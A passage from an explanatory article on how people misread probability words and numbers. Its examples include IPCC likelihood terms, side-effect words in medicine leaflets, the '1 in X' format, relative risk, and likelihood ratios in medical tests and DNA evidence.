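Even when shown the range, people in the 2014 study gave matching estimates only about 40% of the time. For American intelligence reports, estimates matched 82% of the time when the ranges appeared in brackets. The IPCC's ranges for the extreme words are harder to match because they are narrow ("very likely" covers only 10 percentage points). Wintle and colleagues also suspect that the overlapping ranges confuse people.

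Readers' own opinions may also affect their answers. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that the researchers had taken care to stress that they were not asking for opinions, but that some people may be unable to suppress them. Someone who doubts climate science may answer 60% to "very likely (greater than 90%)" because they believe the probability is 60%. In the study, this answer counts as a misreading even if the person understood the sentence.

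The Illinois study found no consistent link between people's attitudes to climate change and how they read probability words. But in 2012, Budescu, Por and Broomell surveyed a national sample of Americans and found that readings varied with ideology and beliefs about the climate. Adding numbers helped regardless of people's views, so a writer can decide to print the range without knowing a reader's politics.

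Two Indian IPCC authors responded differently to the findings. Shreekant Gupta told Verma and colleagues that the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change the existing terms, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood the terms, since Sherman Kent's colleagues did not object to "serious possibility" either.

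Another approach is to change the definitions to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used American answers from the 2014 study to find the range that best fitted each word, then checked the new ranges against British and Australian answers. The share of answers that matched the ranges rose from about a quarter to between 40% and 50%, roughly what brackets achieve. But one of their two methods gave "likely" a range of 45–65% and the other 40–75%, so scientists could call an event "likely" when it would probably not happen. The new ranges for "very likely" start at 65% or 75%, so the IPCC would also need another term for what it now calls "very likely".

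### From English to Chinese

Definitions fitted to American readers may not suit others. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) compared how British and Chinese people interpreted the IPCC's seven terms, using the Chinese translations from the IPCC's own report. Participants saw only the words, without sentences or a table. The first study had 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, in eastern China. The second had 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan.

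The IPCC's Chinese term for "likely" is *kěnéng*. Chinese readers in both studies gave it a median probability of 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not". They gave "very likely" a median of 70%, although the IPCC uses it to mean over 90%. *Kěnéng* can also mean "possible", a word that Kent wanted to keep free of any odds. Earlier research had found Chinese speakers using *kěnéng* for probabilities from 20% to 95%.

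The Chinese report mistranslated "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng*, which means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students put its probability at zero. The official Chinese text could therefore describe as impossible an event that the scientists gave a 30% chance. For their other comparisons, Harris and colleagues replaced *bù kěnéng* with *bú dà kěnéng*, a better translation of "unlikely".

The British readers did better overall, but most still did not put the seven terms in the IPCC's order. Only 37% of the London students did so, compared with 6% of those in Jinan, and in the parks the figures were 20% and 9%. However, more Chinese than British readers in the parks understood "very unlikely" as the IPCC intended. One British participant, overheard thinking aloud, planned to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded very positive.

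These studies cannot separate the effect of translation from that of culture, and people from one city do not represent a country. But they show that a translator can choose the dictionary equivalent of "likely" and still change the probability readers infer. Numbers avoid most of this problem, apart from differences in decimal marks. In the 2014 study, readers of different languages interpreted the sentences more similarly when the numerical ranges were included.

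### Severe outcomes

The same word can convey different probabilities even within one language. Harris and Corner found in 2011 that people take a probability word to mean a higher number when the outcome is very bad than when it is more neutral. "Unlikely" may therefore convey a higher probability in a sentence about a deadly flood than in one about light rain, even if the forecaster means 20% in both. People also tend to give lower numbers for rare events. Severe events are often rare, so the two effects can partly cancel.

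Readers sometimes have good reason to adjust for severity, because people soften bad news. Teigen describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but a patient who took the word literally would underestimate the risk.

*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports two studies in which weather forecasters in Southeast Asia classified the likelihood of events for warnings. Most tended to choose a higher category when the impact was more severe, although the World Meteorological Organization's guidelines imply that likelihood and severity are independent. The pattern was weaker in Malaysia and the Philippines, perhaps because the forecasters there were not answering in their first language. If forecasters raise the category because a storm is dangerous, and the public then interprets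 that category as a higher probability for the same reason, the two errors will add together.

### Quoting and translating an official "likely"

Few people encounter the IPCC's probability terms in a full report. Mother Jones observed that the press usually quotes one sentence from each report, about whether humans are causing global warming. The IPCC called this "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. The widely read summaries for policymakers defined these terms in a footnote, which a journalist quoting the sentence would normally omit. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* added the numerical probability in 2013, but an ABC News report played a clip of an official saying "extremely likely" without explaining the term.

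Anyone who quotes or translates such a sentence can avoid the problem by giving the range and its source, as in "likely (66–100% on the IPCC's scale)". Replacing the word with the nearest term from the reader's own scale is riskier. For example, the IPCC's "likely" covers part of "likely" and all of "very likely" and "almost certain" on the scale American analysts use, so no single term on that scale has the same meaning.

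## "Common" and "rare" side effects in medicine leaflets

Readers of European medicine leaflets misjudge the official ranges for frequency words by much more than readers of American intelligence reports misjudge "likely", which the average reader places inside its official range. The European Commission's 1998 guidelines for these leaflets assigned ranges to five words for how often a side effect occurs. Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010) point out in *Risk communication in clinical trials* that the Commission did not base the words on input from patients.

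| Word | Official meaning | As a percentage | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| very common | 1 in 10 or more | 10% or more | 60% |
| common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1–10% | 59% |
| uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1–1% | 18% |
| rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01–0.1% | 10% |
| very rare | under 1 in 10,000 | under 0.01% | – |

The official scale appears in *Words or numbers? Communicating risk of adverse effects in written consumer health information*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues. The average readings come from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. This 2021 review of 33 studies pooled the percentages that members of the public gave for each word.

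Readers' average estimate falls inside the official range only for "very common", whose range is wide (10% to 100%). The average for "common" is about six times the top of its range, and the average for "rare" is about a hundred times the top. Each official range is a tenth of the one above it, but readers hardly distinguish "common" from "very common" and give "rare" a little over half the probability of "uncommon". Individual answers also vary so much that those for "rare" (0 to 80%) overlap with those for "common" (10% to 100%).

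The severity of the side effect made only a modest difference. People estimated the chance of a "common" side effect at 43% if it was severe and 50% if it was mild. Harris and Corner found the opposite. Perhaps patients assume that a drug that often did serious harm would not be on sale.

### Words against numbers

These averages alone do not show that numbers would work better. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) tested that with 120 people at heart clinics in Leeds who were taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Each person read about one side effect of their medicine. For constipation, half saw the word "common" and half saw 2.5%. For pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, half saw "rare" and half saw 0.04%. Everyone then estimated how likely the side effect was.

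People who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its likelihood at 34.2% on average, while those who read the number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on leaflet rules, reports these results.

Patients who were given the number made much better estimates, but they still overestimated the risk, by a factor of about three for constipation and fifty for pancreatitis. As in the climate studies, a few careless answers can account for much of this, since one person in a group of thirty who answers 50% raises the average by 1.7 points. Some patients may also have understood the number but thought their own risk was higher than average, as Büchter and colleagues suggest.

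The meta-analysis by Büchter and colleagues combined ten British trials, including this one. Estimates were higher with words in every category:

| Official word | How much higher the average estimate was with the word than with a number |
|---|---|
| very common | 32 percentage points |
| common | 35 points |
| uncommon | 11 points |
| rare | 10 points |

Two research groups ran all ten trials, and in nine trials the participants only imagined that they had been prescribed the drug. The Leeds patients were actually taking it, and their results fit the pattern.

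Yang and colleagues also describe a national survey of 1,003 English adults, in which people made little distinction between "very common" and "common". When the side effect was mild, 84.4% correctly thought "very common" meant more than 1 in 10, but 81.2% wrongly thought "common" meant the same.

### Does the answer scale exaggerate the problem?

Most of these studies asked for a percentage between 0 and 100, which may suggest to people that the researchers don't expect an answer like 0.05%. In one study, 262 women with breast cancer instead chose from a short list of frequencies, none higher than 1 in 100. The 2021 review mentions this study in a footnote but left it out of the averages because of that list. For "rare", 58% of the women chose 1 in 10,000. For "uncommon", the most popular answer was 1 in 1,000. Both answers agree with the European scale, although the list did not allow large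 errors.

Cheung and colleagues reversed the question, giving 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore five frequencies and asking which official word best described each.

| Frequency | Official word | Patients who chose it | Most popular choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | very common | 56% | very common |
| 1 in 40 | common | 49% | common |
| 1 in 200 | uncommon | 29% | common (45%) |
| 1 in 4,000 | rare | 24% | uncommon (34%) |
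| 1 in 20,000 | very rare | 42% | very rare |

The patients' answers were fairly close to the official scale, and their mistakes tended to be words for a higher risk. They had an advantage over most readers because they had just seen a card that gave the risks of several side effects in both numbers and the official words. Someone who calls a 0.5% risk "common" is unlikely to also believe that "common" means 59%, so people probably have no fixed number for these words and work one out from the examples or choices they are given. A patient reading a leaflet at home has no list of choices, so it is hard to know which study comes closest to what that patient would think.

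This objection doesn't invalidate the comparison between words and numbers, because both groups in each trial answered on the same scale. People shown a number could copy it down, but some trials also asked how likely the side effect seemed on a six-point scale, where they had no number to copy. People shown "common" still rated the side effect 1.4 points higher than people shown the equivalent number.

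### COVID-19 vaccines

American health authorities also described the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines as "common" or "rare", without following the European scale. In January 2022, Rosen, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 939 American adults to read either these words or the published percentages (*Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, 2023). None had received all their doses. The researchers asked each participant, "What is your risk" of each side effect after the next dose?

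| Side effect | Word | Published risk | Average estimate, word | Average estimate, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fatigue | common | 47% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| headache | common | 41% | 45.4% | 40.9% |
| fever | common | 8% | 41.4% | 15.4% |

People who saw "common" gave estimates that averaged between 41% and 50% for each of the three side effects. This was about right for headache and fatigue, so testing only those two could have made the word seem to work well. But even for these, individual estimates varied widely. The standard deviation for headache was 29 percentage points with the word and 17 with the number, so many people's estimates were far too high or far too low.

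The fourth risk was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, described to participants as either "rare" or "0.001205%". That percentage is about 1 in 83,000, which European regulators would call "very rare". Participants who saw the word gave a median estimate of 2%. Those who saw the number gave a median estimate of 0.001%, but a quarter of them answered 1% or more.

Because the survey asked people about their own risk, some answers may reflect distrust of the vaccine rather than a misreading of the text. But random assignment should have spread distrustful people evenly between the two groups, so distrust cannot easily explain why the groups' answers differed.

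### Putting the word beside the number

European guidance now tells drug companies to print a number with the word, as in "very common, more than 1 in 10 people". According to Yang and colleagues, an audit of 100 leaflets found this format in 66% of those for frequently dispensed products. Britain's medicines regulator and its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also backed combined formats. They had no apparent evidence for doing so, according to ISRCTN's *Are people's perceived risks of medicine side effects affected by the words* (2014), the registration of a trial meant to provide some.

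In that trial, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf showed 339 users of a cancer information website the side effects of paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug. Some saw only a number, and others saw the official word as well. Yang and colleagues report that adding the word raised the average estimate for every side effect, and that four of the increases were statistically significant. Changing "may affect" to "will affect" made no real difference.

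*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extra word made the side effects seem more likely without making people more worried about them. The paper is one of a series of reviews by Making Numbers Meaningful, an American project that examined 316 articles on communicating health probabilities. The review still rates the evidence on combined formats as insufficient, because the few good studies conflict. Alongside the trial's results, the University of York also cautioned that this was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online.

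Mandel and Irwin found that adding "likely" to "60%–90%" neither helped nor harmed readers, but putting "common" beside a number in leaflets seems to do some harm. The two results are compatible because most people already take "likely" to mean something between 60% and 90%, whereas they take "common" to mean about 50% and the number beside it is 10% or less. A reader who tries to reconcile the two will overestimate the risk. Adding a number is still better than using the word alone. *A systematic review of factors associated with side-effect expectations from medical interventions* found two studies in which people expected side effects more strongly after reading words alone than after reading words with numbers.

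Leaflets also tend to print only one end of the official range. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets* gives the usual wording as "common (up to 1 in 10)", which leaves out the lower limit of 1 in 100. An example in the registration of Knapp's trial leaves out the upper limit instead, saying that a common side effect "may affect more than 1 in 100 people". A patient could reasonably take the first to mean 10% and the second to mean 1%. When the manufacturer knows the actual frequency, printing it is better than using either wording. In an experiment with 134 people on the side effects of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, exact frequencies produced more accurate estimates than ranges did for two of four side effects and for the overall risk.

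### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

A writer who leaves out the word can still express a 5% risk as "5%", "5 in 100" or "1 in 20". The first two seem to be interchangeable as far as the size of the risk is concerned. Ancker and colleagues found five reasonably credible comparisons between percentages and frequencies with a fixed denominator such as 100 or 1,000, and none showed a difference in how large the risk seemed. (The example in their summary table compares "a 1% chance" with "a 10 in 100 chance", which is a slip, since 10 in 100 is 10%.)

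There is less agreement on which format people read more accurately. The companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), covers whether people can find a number in a text, remember it and calculate with it. One good study found that readers picked percentages out of a table more easily than frequencies. Two others reached opposite conclusions about which format people remember better, and another found no difference. *Perceived risk of medicine side effects* (Knapp, Gardner and colleagues) reports two experiments on a patient website in which some readers seemed more accurate with frequencies than with percentages. These findings give a writer little reason to prefer either format.

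The reviews do support some smaller recommendations. People calculate better when the denominators match, so a leaflet that gives one risk as "3 in 100" should give the next as "2 in 100", not "20 in 1,000". Whole numbers are easier to remember than decimals. In a large study of cancer risks, recall fell with each extra decimal place, up to three. Extra digits also made a risk seem larger, and people most trusted percentages with no more than one decimal place.

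People tend to find "1 in 20" larger and more worrying than "5 in 100" or "5%". This "1 in X" effect is moderate in size and appeared in 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues considered. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues calculate that a doctor would have to use the format with about seven patients for one of them to come away with a higher estimate of the risk (*Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios*, 2017). People who are good with numbers are as susceptible as everyone else.

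A patient may know that "1 in 20" means 5% and still find it more worrying, so the extra worry is not necessarily a misreading. However, Sirota and colleagues cite a combined analysis of four experiments in which people shown risks in this form also overestimated them, and by more than people shown the same risks with a larger denominator. So at least part of the effect is on how likely people think the side effect is.

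Nobody is sure why risks seem larger in the "1 in X" format. Sirota and colleagues suggest that people mostly see it used for small risks of bad outcomes, which they tend to overestimate anyway, and that the habit carries over to any risk in that format. Patients are unlikely to notice the effect in themselves because, like participants in most studies, they see one format at a time and have nothing to compare it with (Pighin and colleagues, 2023).

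The "1 in X" format is widespread. Sirota and colleagues asked 131 British family doctors how they would tell a pregnant woman her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The doctors chose "1 in X" 80% of the time, whether the patient was good or bad with numbers. The study also examined 92 Spanish medicine leaflets, all of which used the format. On the website of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), 46% of the numerical risks were in this format, 41% were percentages and 14% were other frequencies.

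Doctors who mostly use words to describe risks to patients, as many say they do, may therefore switch to "1 in X", the least neutral numerical format, when they do use a number. One practical reason is that "1 in 4,000" is easier to say than "0.025%". The NHS website used "1 in X" for 81% of risks below 1%. A fixed denominator can also express such small risks, as in "25 in 100,000", and it makes them easier to compare, because with "1 in X" a reader has to remember that 1 in 400 is a smaller risk than 1 in 300.

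The European scale uses "1 in X" limits. A leaflet that follows the guidance therefore combines a word that raises people's estimates with a number in a format that also tends to raise them.

### "Cuts the risk in half"

So far the question has been how to state one risk. Patients deciding whether to take a drug also need to know how much it changes a risk, and that brings in a further choice. If a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 5%, there are three usual ways to describe the benefit:

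absolute reduction = risk without the drug − risk with it = 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points

relative reduction = absolute reduction / risk without the drug = 5 / 10 = 50%

number needed to treat = 1 / absolute reduction = 1 / 0.05 = 20

The last figure means 20 people have to take the drug for one of them to avoid a heart attack. If the drug lowered the risk from 2% to 1%, the relative reduction would still be 50%, but 100 people would have to take it for one to benefit. A patient who hears only that a drug "cuts the risk in half" cannot tell these cases apart.

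The relative figure is more persuasive. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found that it made people more willing to act than the two risks or the difference between them in 14 of 17 comparisons. In one trial, *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*, 770 people decided whether to start taking statins after reading about the benefit in one of six formats. With the relative reduction, 86% said yes, compared with between 60% and 69% for the other five formats. When asked which presentation they preferred, 51% of participants chose the relative reduction and 4% the absolute one, so letting patients choose the format would not protect them from the relative figure's influence.

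The way a drug's benefit is presented also influences doctors. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* describes a survey that asked family doctors to imagine being a 55-year-old woman and say whether they would take a drug. Of those told that it would reduce their risk of dying from heart disease over ten years by 50%, 68% said yes. In another group, told that it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% said yes. Both versions describe the same change in risk, a fall from 2% to 1%. The comparison exaggerates the influence of relative risk, though, because the second version also talks about surviving instead of dying.

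Readers can also misread relative figures. In the *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, dentists read about a gum treatment for patients who had a 4% risk of losing several teeth. The treatment reduced that risk by 25%, so it would prevent this tooth loss in 1 patient in 100. Many dentists thought the figure was 25 in 100, because they applied the 25% to all 100 patients instead of to the 4 who would otherwise lose teeth. Absolute numbers helped only slightly, and most dentists misunderstood those as well.

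Relative figures affect readers just as strongly when the news is bad. In 1995, news reports and letters to British doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Büchter and colleagues write that many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra case per 7,000 women.

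### Understanding a risk and agreeing to take the drug

A format can change how large a risk seems, what a patient decides, or both. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews grade the evidence for each effect separately. A "strong" grade generally means several credible findings agree.

| Choice of format | How large the risk or benefit seems | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| European word instead of its number | risk seems larger (strong) | words have more influence (strong) |
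| "1 in X" instead of other numbers | risk seems larger (strong) | more influence (moderate) |
| percentage instead of a fixed-denominator frequency | no difference (strong) | conflicting findings |
| relative instead of absolute change | benefit seems larger (strong) | more influence (strong) |
| number needed to treat instead of other formats | – | less influence (strong) |
| a story about one patient added to a number | risk seems larger (moderate) | more influence (moderate) |

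Neither column shows whether people understood the number correctly. Ancker and colleagues covered that in their review of finding, remembering and calculating, and rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient. The best evidence that words cause misunderstanding comes from trials, such as the one in Leeds, that compared people's estimates with the intended probability.

In the trials that Büchter and colleagues combined, people were more willing to take a drug when they saw the frequency of its side effects in numbers rather than words. On a six-point scale, the difference was 1.45 points for "very common" side effects, 0.90 for "common" ones and 0.39 for "rare" ones. Patients may have good reasons to refuse a drug, so greater willingness is not an improvement in itself. But a patient who refuses because "common" sounded like a 50% chance has overestimated the risk.

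The Singapore study found no such effect. About a third of patients were willing to join an imaginary drug trial whether they read about the side effects in frequencies, percentages or words. The researchers then showed everyone all three formats together, and willingness rose by similar amounts in each group. Patients already living with cancer or arthritis may have cared more about pain relief than the exact risk.

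Misreading the official words may also affect patients' expectations less than the estimates suggest. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets*, which used the English survey, concluded that people's estimates for the words had little if any influence on whether they expected side effects themselves. In that survey, 45% thought they were likely to get a "common" side effect, but only 6% a "rare" one. Many people who put "rare" at 10% or more presumably still did not expect to get one.

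People's expectations may in turn affect how they feel after taking a pill. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which everyone took a placebo. Some participants read about possible side effects in the standard way, and others read the same information stated as how many people would not be affected. In the first group, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% in the second. Yang and colleagues found no study directly showing that better leaflets reduce medication errors, hospital admissions or deaths.

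## Likelihood ratios in medical tests and in court

A patient who tests positive for a disease wants to know the chance of having it. Published accuracy figures instead show how often people with the disease test positive and how often people without it do. A juror who hears that a suspect's DNA matches a sample from the crime scene has the same difficulty. A likelihood ratio combines the two accuracy figures into one number, but the reader still has to work out what it implies for this patient or suspect, and most who try get it wrong.

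### One positive mammogram

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, takes breast cancer screening as an example. In the region concerned, 1% of women have the disease. Of women with cancer, 90% test positive (the test's sensitivity). Of women without it, 9% test positive anyway (the false-positive rate). The likelihood ratio is 90/9, or 10, and a positive result changes the odds as follows:

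odds before the test = 1 to 99

odds after a positive result = 10 to 99

probability of cancer = 10 / (10 + 99) = 9.2%

Natural frequencies give the same answer with less arithmetic. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive. So about 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer.

Gigerenzer gave the percentages to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session and asked for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Sixty per cent answered 80% to 90%. They had apparently confused the chance of a positive result if a woman has cancer (90%) with the chance of cancer if she has a positive result (9%). Another 19% answered 1%, which is the chance before any test. After the session, 87% could convert the percentages into natural frequencies and find the answer, though that doesn't show how many could still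 do it a month later.

When a doctor mistakes a test's sensitivity for the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease, the size of the error depends on how common the disease is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gives an example from Germany's public health institute about a rapid COVID-19 test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and so a likelihood ratio of 40. If 5 people in 10,000 have the virus, a positive result means a 2% chance of infection. If 1,000 in 10,000 have it, the same result means an 82% chance. The doctor's estimate of 80% would be about right during a large outbreak but 40 times too high when the virus is rare.

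Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this kind, all in percentages, to 30 hospital doctors and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. Participants also rated their certainty, and when the researchers weighted the answers by certainty, wrong answers outweighed right ones in every group. Specialists and senior doctors did better than junior doctors, but doctors as a whole did not do significantly better than students. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest difference.

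### Why studies of natural frequencies seemed to disagree

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a review of 35 studies, found that people understood test results better in natural frequencies than in percentages. Their average score was 0.69 standard deviations higher with natural frequencies. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical reader of natural frequencies would outscore about three quarters of those who read percentages. The results did not differ between health professionals and the public. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, and none of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards.

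In the same year, a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for describing the benefits and harms of treatments. Gigerenzer, who coined the term with a colleague, replied that the study had only compared percentages, such as "2% of people who took the drug had diarrhoea", with simple frequencies, such as "20 in every 1,000". A natural frequency counts people who have two things in common, such as the 9 women who have cancer and test positive.

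Such a count is easier to use because it already reflects how rare the disease is, whereas a reader given the 90% and the 9% still has to combine them with the 1%. This advantage does not apply to a leaflet that gives the risk of one side effect, because that risk requires no such calculation. The terms are easy to mix up, and even the Cochrane summary illustrates a "frequency" with "100 of 1000", which is a simple frequency.

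Most people fail to work out the chance of disease even when given natural frequencies. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) cites a combined analysis in which 76% of participants failed.

### What doctors do with a likelihood ratio

*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which only 17% of health professionals could define a positive likelihood ratio, while 76% could define sensitivity. The review also found six studies that compared the two measures. Three found that likelihood ratios led to better estimates of the chance of disease, and three did not.

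The technical term may be part of the difficulty. In *Communicating accuracy of tests to general practitioners*, Steurer, Fischer and colleagues asked 263 Swiss family doctors to estimate the chance that a 65-year-old woman with abnormal bleeding had cancer of the womb lining. The doctors were told that 10% of women with this symptom have the cancer and that the woman's ultrasound scan was positive. Dividing a doctor's odds after the scan by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the doctor in effect used. The correct ratio was about 2.

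| Information about the scan's accuracy | Median ratio the doctors in effect used |
|---|---|
| none | 9 |
| sensitivity 80%, specificity 60% | 6 |
| a positive result is twice as frequent in women with the cancer | 3 |

(Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, so 60% means a false-positive rate of 40%.)

The plain wording did best, but partly by luck. In *Simple presentation of test accuracy may lead to inflated disease probabilities*, Bachmann, Steurer and ter Riet (2003) looked again at the 79 doctors who had read that a positive result was "twice as frequent", and found that 25 of them had simply doubled the probability. They should have doubled the odds. Doubling a probability of 10% gives 20%, which is close to the correct 18%, so the mistake did no harm here. Doubling 40% gives 80%, when the correct answer is 57%. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a doctor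 who multiplied a 10% probability by 10 would be certain of cancer in a patient whose chance was 53%.

Doctors struggle even when the likelihood ratio gives them the answer directly. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 874 doctors, mostly British. They all read about a patient who had a 50% chance of an imaginary disease before a blood test came back positive, and a short text gave the test's likelihood ratio as 6. The odds started even, so the positive result made them 6 to 1, or 86%.

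| Format | Doctors who gave the right probability |
|---|---|
| text only | 11.8% |
| text and a chart for drawing a line from the old probability through the ratio to the new one | 25.8% |
| text and a tree of natural frequencies | 35.3% |
| text and a graph of the new probability against the old one | 39.9% |

Doctors who saw the graph or the tree were also somewhat more willing to treat the patient (about 65%, compared with 56% for text only), apparently because they realised how likely the disease was. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same order in an earlier trial, with success rates of 8% for sensitivity and specificity, 34% for likelihood ratios and 73% for a graph.

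One clear advantage of likelihood ratios over natural frequencies is that they are easy to apply to a second test. Schulz and colleagues asked 329 medical and psychology students in Germany about a virus that 10 people in 1,000 have and a test with a ratio of 8. The odds of infection start at 10 to 990. One positive result makes them 80 to 990, and a second makes them 640 to 990, a probability of 39%, provided the two tests don't tend to be wrong for the same people. With natural frequencies, 103 people test positive the first time, and 8 of them are infected. For the second test, the student has to turn the test's accuracy back into percentages and apply them to the 8 infected people and the other 95. About 15 people then test positive again, and about 6 of them are infected.

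| Task | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with odds and ratios |
|---|---|---|
| one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Neither format is good enough for two tests. Students also found the ratios harder to understand, yet rated the same test as more accurate when shown ratios. The questionnaire explained that a positive result increased the "chance" eightfold. A student who applied this to the probability would have raised it from 1% to 8% after one positive result and to 64% after two, which is far too high.

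Doctors overrate tests they use at work as well as those in paper exercises. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, practitioners' estimates implied a likelihood ratio of 21 for a positive exercise test for heart disease, compared with 2.0 to 2.7 in research, but their estimates for urine cultures matched the evidence exactly. *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia* found overestimates for nine of ten signs and test results.

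### A one-in-a-million DNA match

Suppose that DNA from a crime scene matches a suspect, and that one unrelated person in a million would match by chance. If the true source is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is one million. Suppose also that nothing else connects the suspect to the crime, and that 10 million other people could equally well have left the sample. The odds that the suspect is the source are then:

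odds before the match = 1 to 10 million

odds after the match = 1 million to 10 million = 1 to 10

probability = 1 / 11 = 9.1%

This probability is almost the same as that of cancer after a positive mammogram, although the DNA evidence is 100,000 times stronger. Among 10 million other people, about 10 would match by chance, so the suspect is one of about 11 people who match. Gigerenzer's *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites experiments in which such counts helped judges, lawyers and law students understand a DNA match.

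"One in a million" is the chance that a person who is not the source of the DNA would match. The prosecutor's fallacy is to read it as the chance that the suspect is innocent. Someone who makes this mistake will think the suspect is 99.9999% certain to be the source, when the correct figure is 9%. A doctor would make the same mistake by reading the mammogram's 9% false-positive rate as the chance that a positive result is false, and telling the patient she has a 91% chance of cancer. Treating "not the source" as "innocent" is a further error, because a person can leave DNA at a scene without committing the crime.

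How much harm the fallacy does depends on the other evidence.

| Odds that the suspect is the source, before the match | Odds after the match | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 million | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 to 1 million | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 to 100 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

The prosecutor's fallacy barely changes the answer if witnesses and phone records have already narrowed the search to about a hundred people, and it is most dangerous when the match is the only evidence. A defence lawyer can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the match is worthless because about ten other people share it. In the example, the match raised the probability from one in 10 million to one in 11.

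### Do jurors commit the fallacy?

How often people misinterpret likelihood ratios in studies depends heavily on how researchers ask. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers in which people read or heard forensic evidence with a numerical ratio. Some of the experiments showed participants a fallacious statement and asked whether it was correct. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, did this with 541 people recruited online. Among those who had read a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one of two fallacious statements, compared with 78% of those who had read a match probability such as "1 in 100" and 26% of those who had read only a verbal description.

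Other experiments asked people for their own odds or probabilities before and after the evidence, and checked whether the final answer matched the one the fallacy would produce. By that measure, only 2% to 17% committed it. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people in the first kind of experiment agreed with a statement because it resembled the testimony, without noticing that the meaning had changed. That seems likely, but lawyers in real trials also offer jurors statements that resemble the testimony, and jurors who agree with them may be misled as badly as those who commit the fallacy unprompted.

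Jurors' own estimates suggest the opposite problem, that they give the evidence too little weight. When an expert presented a likelihood ratio of one million, the median participant often updated as if it were less than ten. In the DNA example, a juror who did that would still put the chance that the suspect is the source at no more than about one in a million. A juror who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would be almost certain that the suspect is the source.

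Part of this shortfall comes from the way researchers measured it. Many studies asked for whole percentages, and moving from 1% to 99% implies a ratio of only 9,801. Many also asked about guilt, which a match alone cannot prove. Jurors may also reasonably doubt the laboratory. If there is one chance in a thousand that it mixed up the samples and reported a false match, the ratio can't be much more than 1,000, however rare the profile is. Thompson and Newman's participants gave less weight to a shoeprint than to DNA with the same ratio, which suggests that they were judging the method as well as the number. Even so, doubts of this size would not reduce a ratio of a million to ten.

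Participants also paid little attention to differences between large ratios. In one experiment, they gave about the same average probability for ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. In another, 18% of people who compared two match probabilities thought "1 in 100,000" was stronger evidence than "1 in 10 million".

### Words for the strength of evidence

Forensic experts often put the ratio into words, particularly when they have judged it from experience instead of calculating it. Morrison and colleagues give a typical scale, based on guidance from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes.

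| Likelihood ratio | Support for one hypothesis over the other |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | weak |
| 10 to 100 | moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong |
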